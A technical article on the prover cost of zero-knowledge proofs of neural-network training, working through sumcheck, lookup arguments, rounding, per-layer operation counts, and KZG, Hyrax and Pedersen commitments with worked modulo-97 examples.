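# Prover cost of elliptic-curve and small-field hash-based proofs for neural network training

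## What a proof of training states and what its prover pays for

A cryptographic proof of training is data that a developer can use to convince an outsider that a neural network came out of a declared training procedure. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition: a party proves that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and reveals nothing further about either. The party commits to the model and dataset by publishing a short fingerprint of each, which fixes them. The prover makes the proof and the verifier checks it. Making the proof takes far longer than the training it covers, while checking it takes little computation by comparison. The fingerprints can be made with elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break, or with hash functions, which nobody knows how to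 break that way.

### One gradient step and the claim about it

Training repeats a single operation, the gradient step. In a linear layer with weight matrix W, the forward pass multiplies a batch of inputs X by W to get the outputs Z = XW. A loss function scores the output, and its derivative with respect to Z is a matrix G of the same shape, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each output. The backward pass uses G to compute the gradient for the weights, XᵀG, and the gradient passed to the previous layer, GWᵀ. The update then replaces W with W′ = W − η·XᵀG, where η is the learning rate. Real networks stack many such layers, with a non-linear function between them such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

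To prove this step, the prover publishes fingerprints of X, W and W′ and claims to know matrices that match the fingerprints and satisfy every equation above. In *zkDL*, an early system for deep networks, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) cast an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. The two agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimization algorithm and the learning rates, so only the data and weights stay secret. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object that leading developers also keep the architecture secret, and propose putting it in a private specification.

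Regulators would be the main users of proofs of training. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ floating-point operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement relies on what the developer reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar need among states, which might have to check that other parties follow agreed rules. A company that pays for fine-tuning may also want a proof, because it cannot see whether the provider skipped part of its data. There are competing methods for all these uses. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors evaluating records of the computation on isolated machines, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" until they mature.

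A valid proof shows only that its equations hold. It ties the model to a particular dataset but doesn't show that the developer had a right to the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions an attack on proofs of inference (running a finished model). The provider keeps the declared architecture but chooses weights that collapse the computation into that of a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies.

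### A worked example modulo 97

Proof systems compute in a finite field, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided exactly. The standard case is the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13, −1 = 96, and 1/4 = 73, because 4 × 73 = 292 = 3 × 97 + 1.

Weights and inputs are fractions, so the prover first quantizes them: it multiplies by a power of two and rounds to an integer. With a scale of 4, inputs of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and −0.5 and weights of 0.5, −0.25, 0.75 and 1 give these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

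X = [1, 2; 3, −2]  W = [2, −1; 3, 4]  Z = XW = [8, 7; 0, −11]

Each entry of Z is now scaled by 4 × 4 = 16 instead of 4, so the prover must divide it by 4 and round before the next layer can use it. The entry 7 becomes 2 with remainder −1, since 7 = 4 × 2 − 1, and −11 becomes −3 with remainder 1. The witness, which is everything the prover must account for, consists of the inputs, weights, outputs, rounded outputs and remainders. In a gradient step, it also includes the gradients and their remainders.

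Quantization also changes which computation is proved. Graphics processors (GPUs) train in 16-bit and 32-bit floating point, where the result depends on the order of the additions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues stress that existing systems prove a fixed-point version of the computation rather than the one the hardware ran. They consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the purpose of the proof is to establish what the machines did.

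Before any random number enters, the prover commits to X, W and Z. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, a system for proving fine-tuning, list the two properties a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the prover cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, so that the fingerprint gives nothing away. Opening means revealing one value together with a proof that it fits the fingerprint. The schemes used here treat a table as a polynomial, so the prover can open it at points outside the table as well. For Z the polynomial is

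Z(u, v) = (1−u)(1−v)·8 + (1−u)v·7 + u(1−v)·0 + uv·(−11).

When u and v are each 0 or 1, it returns one of the four entries. At other points it combines them, so one wrong entry changes the value almost everywhere.

Suppose the verifier draws u = 5 and v = 3. Then Z(5, 3) = −185, which is 9 modulo 97. If the product is right, the sum X(5, 0)·W(0, 3) + X(5, 1)·W(1, 3) must have the same value, and it does, since 11 × (−7) + (−18) × 6 = −185. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier confirm such a sum without computing each term. The prover sends the polynomial g(t) = 20 + 55t + 11t² and claims that it equals X(5, t)·W(t, 3). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 20 + 86 = 106, which is 9 modulo 97. It then draws t = 2 and computes g(2) = 174, which is 77 modulo 97. The prover opens X at (5, 2) and W at (2, 3), which gives 50 and 19. Their product is 950, which is also 77 modulo 97, so it matches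 g(2). A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n such rounds.

If the prover had written −10 instead of −11, Z(5, 3) would have been 24. The prover would then need a false g that sums to 24, and a false g agrees with the true one at no more than two of the 97 possible values of t. The error also goes undetected if the verifier draws u = 0 or v = 0. Together, these cases give a cheating prover about a 4 percent chance of success, which is far too high for security. Doubling the size of the field roughly halves this chance. Provers that keep their data in a small field therefore draw the random challenges from an extension field, a much larger field built from the small one.

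The prover needs another tool for rounding. The equation 7 = 4q + r has the correct solution q = 2, r = −1, but modulo 97 it also has q = 50, r = 1, since 201 = 2 × 97 + 7. To exclude such solutions, the prover must show that each remainder lies in {−2, −1, 0, 1} and that each quotient is small, say between −8 and 7. It does this with a lookup argument, which proves that every value in a list appears in a fixed table. In the version that Liao and colleagues use, the prover commits to the number of times each table entry occurs. For the remainders above, those counts are 0, 1, 2 and 1. The verifier draws a random β, and the sum of 1/(β + value) over the list must equal the same sum over the table, weighted by the counts. The prover handles non-linear functions and their derivatives in the same way, using a table of input–output pairs.

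In practice, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the messages so far, so no verifier has to send challenges. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check.

### The interactive part and the commitment

The example has two separable parts: the exchange of polynomials and random points, and the fingerprint that stops the prover from changing X, W or Z after seeing the challenges. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes this as the normal way to design a proof system. The designer starts with a protocol that is secure if the prover behaves in some restricted way, then adds cryptography that forces the prover to behave that way. Xia and colleagues call the interactive part and the commitment "largely independent choices". One of the provers they measured, the open-source Expander, proves the same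 transformer block with either of two elliptic-curve commitments, Hyrax and KZG, or with a hash-based one, Orion.

*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) divides most of the prover's work into committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. An elliptic-curve prover commits by computing a weighted sum of many curve points. A hash-based prover expands the data with an error-correcting code and hashes the result into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root is the commitment. Both provers must also first compute the witness.

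The designer has less freedom in choosing the field than in choosing the interactive part. An elliptic-curve commitment multiplies curve points by the data, so the field's size is tied to the curve's, about 256 bits. A hash function accepts any data, so the designer can use a field of 31 or 64 bits, whose elements fit in one machine word. Changing the commitment therefore usually changes the field too. Xia and colleagues say this happened in their own Expander comparison, where the elliptic-curve runs used a 254-bit field and the hash-based run used a 31-bit one, so the measured difference reflects both changes together.

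| Interactive part | Elliptic-curve commitment, field of about 256 bits | Hash-based commitment, usually a small field |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | zkDL, zkLoRA, Expander with Hyrax or KZG | Expander with Orion, sumcheck provers with WHIR |
| Polynomials in one variable | Plonk with KZG | Classical STARKs with FRI |

The label "STARK-style" covers both entries in the right-hand column. A classical STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge) records a computation as a table of successive states, turns the columns into polynomials in one variable and checks them with FRI, a hash-based test that a list of values comes from a low-degree polynomial. Newer designs keep sumcheck and replace only the commitment. The book chapter *Frontiers and Open Problems* gives the example of WHIR, published in 2025, which provides a hash-based commitment for sumcheck provers so that they don't have to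 switch to the classical design. This matters for neural networks because a matrix product is already a sum of products, so sumcheck can be applied to it directly.

### Why a quantum computer separates the two designs

Elliptic-curve commitments are binding only while the discrete logarithm problem stays hard. The problem is to find the number x for which H is x times G, given two points G and H on the curve. Shor's algorithm would solve it quickly on a large enough quantum computer by finding a hidden period in the curve's arithmetic. A prover who can compute such logarithms can open one commitment to different values and so prove false statements. Hash functions have no such periodic structure. The best known quantum attack on them is Grover's search, which gives a quadratic speedup, and according to *Frontiers and Open Problems*, doubling the length of the hash output cancels that speedup.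 This shows only that no effective attack is known, which is why Xia and colleagues write "plausibly post-quantum".

### Prover overhead, and when two figures compare

Prover overhead is the time to produce a proof divided by the time to run the proved computation normally, on stated hardware. A proof that takes 100 seconds for a training step that takes 0.1 seconds has an overhead of 1,000. "Normally" means in ordinary software and in the number format a developer would use. Xia and colleagues divide by the time the unmodified step takes in PyTorch, the standard training library, in 16-bit floating point on the same machine.

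An overhead ratio can mislead through its denominator, the time for the reference training step, as much as through its numerator, the proving time. The prover of Liao and colleagues, since renamed VeriLoRA, has a published overhead of about 1,000, but Xia and colleagues measured it at between 5,000 and 11,100. The proving times behind the two figures are of the same order, so most of the disagreement must come from the reference step. Some papers also use "overhead" to mean something other than this ratio. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a single-digit percentage for their design, but this is how much the training cluster slows down while it records commitments. It excludes the work of proving the steps that an auditor later picks.

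Two overheads are comparable only if the following agree, or if someone has corrected for the difference:

- The statement. A forward pass, a fine-tuning step and a full gradient step are different computations, and batch size and input length belong to the description. Some proofs avoid the steps altogether: *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies a property of the finished checkpoint, at a cost that does not grow with the length of the run.
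- The hardware, for the proof and for the reference run. A prover on a server processor set against training on a GPU gives a ratio that mixes two machines.
- The security level, in bits. At 128 bits the best known attack needs about 2¹²⁸ operations. The figure should say whether the attacker has a quantum computer.
- The number format: the width of the fixed-point values, the field that holds them, and the floating-point format of the reference run.
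- Zero knowledge. In the example the verifier learned the values 50 and 19, which are facts about secret matrices, and a prover that hides them does extra work. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people often attach "ZK" to proofs that are merely short.
- One-off costs, such as generating keys and committing to weights that never change. In low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the base model alone, one commitment to the base model serves every step. In full training the weights change at each step, and the prover has to commit to them again every time.

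## Counting the work in one gradient step

A prover's time depends mostly on how many numbers it commits to, how many lookups it proves and how many field multiplications its sumchecks need. These counts follow from the network and the batch, so a developer can work them out before choosing a curve, a hash function or a field. In a linear layer, the matrix products make up nearly all the arithmetic of training but add little to the proof. Most of the prover's work comes from rounding and non-linear functions.

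### The three products of a linear layer

For a linear layer with inputs X, weights W and outputs Y, a gradient step computes

Y = XW

dX = dY·Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ·dY

Y and dY are the Z and G described earlier, and dX and dW are the gradients for the inputs and weights. The forward pass needs only the first product, so a proof of inference covers a third of the multiplications. In zkDL, Sun and colleagues prove the same three equations for each layer, except that they omit dX for the first layer because its inputs are the training data.

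Suppose the batch has *T* tokens and the layer maps *a* numbers per token to *b* numbers. Each entry of *Y* is a sum of *a* products, each entry of *dX* a sum of *b* products, and each entry of *dW* a sum of *T* products. Each of the three matrix products therefore takes *T·a·b* multiply-adds. The six matrices hold far fewer values, 2(*Ta* + *ab* + *Tb*) in total, since *dX*, *dW* and *dY* have the same shapes as *X*, *W* and *Y*.

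### Reducing a matrix product to two vectors

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, found a way to prove a matrix product without going through its individual multiplications. Take 2,048 tokens and a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, so that X and Y each have 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns. A row number i then has 11 bits and a column number j has 12. The multilinear extension of Y is the polynomial

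Y(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ eq(u, i) · eq(v, j) · Y[i, j]

where u stands for 11 field elements and v for 12. The weight eq(u, i) is a product with one factor for each bit of i: the matching element of u if the bit is 1, and one minus that element if the bit is 0. This is the polynomial from the 2 by 2 example with more variables. No variable appears with a power above one, which is the meaning of "multilinear", and only one such polynomial fits a given table.

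The verifier draws u and v at random, and the prover states the value of Y(u, v). If the product is right, each Y[i, j] equals the sum of X[i, k]·W[k, j] over k. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

Y(u, v) = Σₖ x[k] · w[k]

with x[k] = Σᵢ eq(u, i) · X[i, k] and w[k] = Σⱼ eq(v, j) · W[k, j].

The vector x is a randomly weighted sum of the rows of X, and w is a randomly weighted sum of the columns of W. In the 2 by 2 example, u = 5 gives the two rows the weights −4 and 5, which combines [1, 2] and [3, −2] into [11, −18]. For the larger layer, this reduces a claim about 34 billion multiplications to a claim about the inner product of two 4,096-entry vectors.

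Sumcheck then halves the vectors in each round. The prover splits x into halves x₀ and x₁ and w into halves w₀ and w₁, and sends the quadratic polynomial

g(t) = Σ ((1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁) · ((1−t)·w₀ + t·w₁)

where the sum runs over the 2,048 positions in a half. As in the small example, the verifier checks g(0) + g(1) and draws a random r. The prover replaces x by (1−r)·x₀ + r·x₁ and treats w in the same way. The claim is now that the two shorter vectors have the inner product g(r). After 12 rounds each vector has shrunk to one number. These two numbers are the values of X and W at random points, and the prover opens its commitments to X and W there.

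A wrong Y agrees with the right one at the random point with probability at most 23 divided by the size of the field, where 23 is the number of variables. Each of the 12 rounds adds at most 2 to that numerator, for a total of 47. Thaler used the field of integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, so the probability of successful cheating is at most about 2⁻⁵⁵.

The two backward products work the same way. Transposing a matrix only swaps the two arguments of its polynomial, so the prover can use one commitment to W for both Y = XW and dX = dY·Wᵀ. The sumcheck for dX runs over the 4,096 output columns, and the one for dW runs over the 2,048 tokens, which takes 11 rounds. The prover then has claims about X, W and dY at two points each. It can merge each pair into a claim at a single point with another sumcheck, which takes a few multiplications per matrix entry.

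Freivalds' older check also avoids repeating the product. The verifier picks a random vector s and compares Y·s with X·(W·s). The prover does no work beyond computing the product, but the verifier needs the whole of Y. With sumcheck, the verifier needs only one value of Y, and the protocol ends with one value of X and one of W. If X came from an earlier matrix product, the next sumcheck can start from the claim about X, so the prover doesn't have to send or commit to X. Thaler's example squares an n×n matrix k times in succession. The prover would have to send about k·n² values for Freivalds' check, while sumcheck requires n² for the final result and a number proportional to k·log n for the proof.

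### What the products cost

Computing x takes one multiplication per entry of X, and computing w takes one per entry of W. The next 12 rounds take only about 16,000 multiplications in total, because the vectors halve in length each round. The prover's work is therefore proportional to Ta + ab, the total number of entries in X and W, not T·a·b. The table gives the counts for the example layer.

| Product | Multiply-adds in training | Multiplications to fold the two factors | Rounds |
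|---|---|---|---|
| Y = XW | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 12 |
| dX = dY·Wᵀ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 12 |
| dW = Xᵀ·dY | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 11 |
| Total | 1.03 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 35 |

Each product takes 2¹¹ × 2¹² × 2¹² = 2³⁵ multiply-adds. X, Y, dX and dY have 2²³ entries each, and W and dW have 2²⁴ each, so the six matrices hold 2²⁶ values, or 6.7 × 10⁷. The number of folding multiplications is also 2²⁶, because X, W and dY each enter two products, and the three results, dX, dW and Y, have the same shapes as X, W and dY respectively. If the prover must also compute the starting values of Y, dX and dW at their random points, that adds 3.4 × 10⁷ multiplications, for a total of 1.0 × 10⁸. In a full proof, the check on the rounding of each product already supplies those values.

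The layer thus has 1,536 multiply-adds for every folding multiplication. In general the ratio is 3Tab / 2(Ta + ab + Tb), and the smallest of the three dimensions limits it. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues used batches of up to 64 examples and hidden layers 1,024 wide, where the ratio is about 85. For the small matrices of a rank-8 fine-tuning run on the example layer, it is about 12. A benchmark with small batches or thin matrices therefore overstates how much work proving takes, relative to training, at full scale.

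In Thaler's measurements on one core of an Intel Xeon workstation, a plain C++ program took 2.17 seconds to multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 integer matrices and 18.23 seconds for 2,048 by 2,048. The proof added 0.03 and 0.13 seconds. Doubling the dimension multiplied the running time by about eight and the extra proving time by about four, as the counts predict. The proof added only 0.7 percent at the larger size, partly because the C++ program was unoptimized. A modern GPU library would be orders of magnitude faster. Thaler's verifier also read both matrices itself, so the prover did not have to make any commitments.

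More recent hardware figures support the same conclusion about the products. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a single-GPU prover for language-model inference that uses a 31-bit field and hash-based commitments. Its GPU code reached 371 billion multiplications per second in a degree-4 extension of that field. At this rate, the folding for all three products would take under 0.2 milliseconds, not counting the time to move the matrices through memory.

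### Compiling each multiplication into a circuit

A general-purpose prover takes as input a circuit, which is a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The obvious circuit for an n by n matrix product has n³ multiplication gates, followed by trees of addition gates that sum their outputs. For 512 by 512 matrices, that is about 2²⁸ gates in total. Thaler proved this circuit with the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which runs a sumcheck for each layer of gates in turn. An earlier implementation took 9,759 seconds. Thaler's took 37.85 seconds, and 22.98 seconds once it treated each addition tree as a single step.

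A 2,048 by 2,048 product has 64 times as many multiplications as a 512 by 512 one. If the best of these circuit provers slowed down in proportion, it would need about 25 minutes, whereas the direct sumcheck added 0.13 seconds. The direct prover can also compute the product with any algorithm or library, because the proof refers only to the finished matrices. A circuit prover has to evaluate the gates it was given, so a faster multiplication method doesn't speed it up.

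Circuits also need a lot of memory. Thaler's GPU version proved the 512 by 512 circuit in 1.29 seconds but ran out of its 6 GB of memory on anything larger. The three products of the example layer would need about 2 × 10¹¹ gates, whose values would take up about 820 GB at four bytes each, while the six matrices fit in 270 MB.

The gap grows when the prover must commit to the result of every multiplication, as in many general-purpose systems. The example layer would then need 10¹¹ committed values for its products alone. ZKML and ezkl, two systems Solberg mentions, compile networks into circuits for the general-purpose prover Halo2 and rearrange the circuit's layout to save work.

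### Rounding each product

The prover could prove the three products with little computation, but it must also round each entry of Y back from its doubled scale. Rounding is not a low-degree polynomial, so a sumcheck alone can't handle it, and the prover also needs committed values and lookups.

In Solberg's version, the prover drops k bits from a raw sum s by committing to the rounded value c and proving two lookups. The first shows that s + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏ·c lies between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1. The second shows that c is small, which rules out false solutions such as the quotient 50 in the small example. The prover commits to neither the raw sum nor the remainder. The lookup argument ends in a claim about Y at a random point, and the sumcheck for Y = XW starts from that claim.

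Rounding therefore requires one committed value and two lookups per output, plus a third lookup where a negative k could make the value wrap around the field. Clipping to a fixed 8-bit range, which Solberg uses for the queries, keys and values of attention, requires three committed values and two lookups. The three products of the example layer have 2²⁵ outputs in total. Without the third lookup, rounding them adds 3.4 × 10⁷ committed values and 6.7 × 10⁷ lookups.

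Sun and colleagues avoid lookups by having the prover commit to every bit of each raw output and raw activation gradient, and prove that each bit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0. Their experiments used 32-bit integers, so each value needs at least 32 committed bits, which would total at least 5.4 × 10⁸ bits for Y and dX in the example layer. An advantage for ReLU is that the prover can use the committed sign bit of Y in both passes, since it determines whether the forward pass keeps a value and whether the backward pass keeps its gradient.

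### Activations, normalization and the optimizer

*Sable* covers only the forward pass. The backward counts below extend its methods to training and are estimates of the minimum. Suppose the example layer normalizes its input, applies the smooth activation function SiLU to its output, and updates its weights with AdamW.

**SiLU.** The prover commits to the rounded input and to the function's value. One lookup checks the rounding, and another checks the pair against a table of SiLU values. The table contains only small inputs, so the second lookup also replaces a separate check that the rounded input is small. For the backward pass, the prover also commits to the derivative, which the same table entry can hold. Multiplying the derivative by the incoming gradient doubles the scale again, so the result, dY, needs its own rounding.

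**Normalization.** Solberg's models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root mean square. The prover first rounds the vector to 8 bits, then multiplies it by an inverse square root from a table and rounds again. The inverse square root adds a few values per token, which is negligible here. The two roundings require two committed values and four lookups per entry. Computing the gradient through the normalization takes two more products and at least one more rounding.

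For each weight, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the weight by a multiple of the result. A prover would commit to five values per weight: the rounded gradient, the two new averages, the inverse square root and the new weight. The inverse square root needs a table lookup and the other four values each need a rounding, which brings the total to nine lookups per weight. This count assumes that a single table can cover the range of the squared gradients.

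| Operation | Committed values | Lookups | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing the input | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | Solberg |
| Rounding Y and applying SiLU | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Solberg |
| SiLU derivative and rounding dY | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Estimate |
| Rounding dX | 0.8 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Estimate |
| Gradient through the normalization | 0.8 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Estimate |
| AdamW, including the new weights | 8.4 × 10⁷ | 15.1 × 10⁷ | Estimate |
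| Total | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | |

Plain gradient descent, W′ = W − η·dW, would require much less work from the prover than AdamW. The prover can combine the rounding of dW with the update and commit only to the new weight, which reduces the layer's total to about 0.8 × 10⁸ committed values and 1.3 × 10⁸ lookups.

Softmax adds to this count because it belongs to the attention step, not to any one linear layer. In attention, each token computes a score against itself and every earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Solberg's prover commits to one weight and proves one lookup for every score. It works in blocks of 128 by 128 and skips those in which every score would refer to a later token. For 2,048 tokens, this leaves 136 of 256 blocks. With 32 attention heads, which is typical for a model 4,096 wide, the prover handles 7.1 × 10⁷ scores. The backward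 pass needs at least one rounding for each score, so softmax adds about 1.4 × 10⁸ committed values and 2.1 × 10⁸ lookups to a gradient step, nearly as much as the whole table above. Each attention step in a transformer usually comes with four square layers of this kind and the larger feed-forward matrices. Softmax work grows with the square of the input length, so its share of the total is larger for long inputs.

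The backward figures are probably too low, because gradients vary over a much wider range than activations and extra precision makes proving slower. Solberg's cost model predicts that widening just the queries and keys from 8 to 12 bits would make a proof for 4,096 tokens take 1.3 times as long. *zkDL* uses 32-bit integers for training, which also suggests that 8 bits would not be enough.

### Why these counts dominate the proving time

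Rounding and non-linear functions account for more of the prover's work than their counts suggest. The example layer has about 680 multiply-adds for each committed value and 410 for each lookup, but a lookup takes far more work than a multiply-add. Each lookup contributes a fraction to a long sum, which Solberg's prover computes as a tree, adding the fractions in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Adding n₀/q₀ and n₁/q₁ gives (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁), which takes three multiplications, or one at the lowest level, where both numerators are 1. Building the tree therefore takes about two multiplications per lookup. The 2.5 × 10⁸ lookups in the table need 5 × 10⁸ multiplications, more than seven times the folding work for all three matrix products. The prover must then run a sumcheck on every level of the tree. It must also put each committed value through an elliptic-curve or hash-based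 commitment, which takes even more work.

Solberg's timings for a 32-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. In a profile of the main proving pass, one layer took 0.9 seconds for 4,096 tokens. This included 268 ms for preparing data, 133 ms for the rounding and activation checks of the feed-forward part, 119 ms for softmax, and 100 ms for merging claims about committed tables. Solberg does not list a time for the matrix products.

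The totals for the whole model are also close to the layer count. A proof for 4,096 tokens has 8.3 × 10¹⁰ committed values, not counting the weights, and 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens gives roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, or about 1,600 per committed value, compared with 1,024 in the forward rows of the table. The ratio is somewhat better in the real model because several weight matrices share one normalized input.

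AdamW's share of the work shrinks as the batch grows, because its work depends on the number of weights and not on the number of tokens. With 2,048 tokens, AdamW accounts for more than half of the committed values in the table. With a batch of about a million tokens, the other rows would grow 512-fold and AdamW's share would fall to about a quarter of a percent, even though the prover must commit to the changed weights at every step. A measurement on a small batch therefore includes far more optimizer work per token than a large training run would.

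Counting in advance predicts a prover's workload more accurately than it predicts running time. Before building the prover, Solberg estimated the number of committed values for three input sizes, and all three estimates were within about 5 percent of the finished program's counts. The same model's central predictions of running time were too low by factors of 1.6 to 2.5. The error was largest for the smallest input, where the GPU spent much of its time on thousands of short sumcheck rounds, each of which had to wait for the previous one.

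## Pricing elliptic-curve commitments

For the example layer, the prover must commit to about 1.5 × 10⁸ values, prove about 2.5 × 10⁸ lookups and perform about 10⁸ folding multiplications. An elliptic-curve prover uses point additions to commit to the values and 254-bit or 255-bit arithmetic for the rest. The number of point additions depends heavily on the size of the committed numbers. In a large table, a quantized weight takes about one addition and a random field element takes about fifteen.

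An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Adding x copies of a point G gives the point x·G. Repeated doubling computes this in a few hundred additions, even when x is 254 bits long. A commitment is a weighted sum of points, with one weight for each table entry. This sum is called a multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), and its weights are called scalars.

### KZG commitments

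*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) proves neural-network inference using the KZG commitment, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in 2010. The commitment requires a structured reference string, which consists of the points G, τ·G, τ²·G and so on, one for each table entry, where τ is a random number that nobody may know. The prover treats the table entries as the coefficients of a polynomial f in one variable, multiplies each coefficient by the matching point and adds the results. The sum is f(τ)·G, which the prover can compute without learning τ.

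To open f at a point x, the prover states y = f(x) and divides f(X) − y by X − x. The division leaves no remainder exactly when y is correct. The prover sends q(τ)·G, the commitment to the quotient q, and the verifier checks that (τ − x)·q(τ) = f(τ) − y. The verifier sees τ, q(τ) and f(τ) only as multiples of curve points, so it checks the equation with a pairing, an operation that can check one multiplication between such hidden numbers.

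The output table from the modulo 97 example, with entries 8, 7, 0 and −11, becomes f(X) = 8 + 7X − 11X³. Opening it at x = 2 gives y = −66 and the quotient −11X² − 22X − 37. If τ were 10, f(τ) would be −10,922 and q(τ) would be −1,357. The check holds because 8 × (−1,357) and −10,922 + 66 both equal −10,856.

### Opening a table at a sumcheck point

Sumcheck ends with a claim about a table's multilinear extension, but the original KZG scheme opens only single-variable polynomials, so provers have to adapt it.

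*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a multilinear version with one secret number per variable. The prover subtracts one half of the table from the other and commits to the differences. It then folds the two halves together with the first coordinate of the opening point, as in sumcheck, and repeats both steps with the next coordinate until one value is left. A table of 2ᵐ entries needs m of these commitments and a reference string of 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 points. On the curve BLS12-381, the opening proof takes 32 + 48m bytes, or 1,184 bytes for 2²⁴ entries.

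HyperKZG keeps the original, shorter reference string. Its prover splits the coefficients into those at even and odd positions, then folds the two groups together using the weights for one variable. In the example, the groups are (8, 0) and (7, −11), and the weights for v = 3 are −2 and 3, which gives 5 − 33X. Folding again for u = 5, with weights −4 and 5, gives −185, the value of Z(5, 3) found earlier. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses HyperKZG to prove sampled parts of inference with a 70-billion-parameter model.

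The prover commits to each folded polynomial, and the verifier checks the folding at a random point ρ. The values of f at ρ and −ρ determine the next polynomial's value at ρ². For example, if ρ = 2, then f(2) = −66 and f(−2) = 82. Half their sum is 8, and their difference divided by 2ρ is −37. Weighting these results by −2 and 3 and adding them gives −127, which matches the next polynomial's value at ρ² = 4, 5 − 33 × 4.

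### Hyrax and Pedersen commitments

To make a Pedersen commitment, the prover multiplies each value by its own fixed curve point, Gᵢ, and adds the results. The prover can also add a random multiple of one more point to hide the values. The scheme needs no pairing, and its setup needs no secret number. Anyone can derive the fixed points by hashing, so no one has to trust the party that chose them.

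Hyrax arranges a table as a square matrix and makes one Pedersen commitment per row. Xia and colleagues found Hyrax-style commitments in two provers for large models, zkLLM for inference and VeriLoRA for fine-tuning. To open the 2 by 2 example at (5, 3), the verifier combines the two row commitments with the weights −4 and 5, which gives a commitment to the combined row, [−32, −83]. The prover can send that row, and the verifier applies the weights −2 and 3 to get −185 again. For longer rows, the prover replaces the row with a short inner-product argument, which halves the row's length in each round.

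Hyrax arranges a table of 2²⁴ entries as 4,096 rows of 4,096 and commits to each row with one point, so the full commitment is 4,096 points, or about 197 kB on BLS12-381. A KZG commitment to the same table is a single 48-byte point. In exchange, Hyrax openings take little computation, because the prover combines the rows with ordinary field arithmetic and does curve operations for only one row.

### What a quantum computer would break

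A large quantum computer would break both kinds of commitment. Anyone who ran Shor's algorithm on the published point τ·G would learn τ and could then compute a proof that passes the KZG check for any false value y. One such computation would compromise every commitment that uses the same reference string. For Pedersen commitments, the attacker would find the number x for which G₂ = x·G₁. The attacker could then raise the second value by 1 and lower the first by x without changing the commitment.

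The attack mainly threatens proofs made after such a machine exists. An older proof with a trustworthy date would remain good evidence, because its prover could not have used the attack. A quantum computer also would not reveal the data inside a blinded Pedersen commitment, because every possible table matches the commitment for some value of the random multiple.

### Counting point additions

Large provers use Pippenger's bucket method, which saves work by sharing it between points instead of multiplying each point by its scalar separately. Separate multiplication with the usual double-and-add method takes an average of 1.5 operations per scalar bit, or 381 for a 254-bit scalar (Ku, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, in *SRE*).

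The prover splits each b-bit scalar into windows of c bits and handles one window position at a time. Within a window, each scalar contributes a digit between 0 and 2ᶜ − 1. The prover keeps one bucket for each non-zero digit and adds every point to the bucket for its digit, which takes at most n additions for n points. It then needs the sum of all buckets, each multiplied by its digit, and computes this with a running sum instead of multiplications. Starting from the highest digit, the prover adds each bucket to the running sum, then adds the running sum to a total. With three buckets the total becomes 3B₃ + 2B₂ + B₁, because the running sum includes B₃ all three times it is added to the total, B₂ twice and B₁ once. This takes two additions per bucket.

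Joining the windows takes only about b doublings in all. The total is therefore about

⌈b/c⌉ · (n + 2ᶜ⁺¹)

point additions. Wider windows reduce the first factor but double the number of buckets with each extra bit.

The 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix of the example layer has exactly 2²⁴ entries. For full-size scalars of 254 bits, the best window width is 20 bits, which gives 13 windows:

13 × (16,777,216 + 2,097,152) ≈ 245 million additions

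This is 14.6 additions per value, 26 times fewer than with double-and-add. Windows of 16 bits would need 271 million additions, and windows of 22 bits would need 302 million. The prover can also use digits from −2¹⁹ to 2¹⁹, since subtracting a point takes the same work as adding it. This halves the number of buckets and lowers the total to 232 million.

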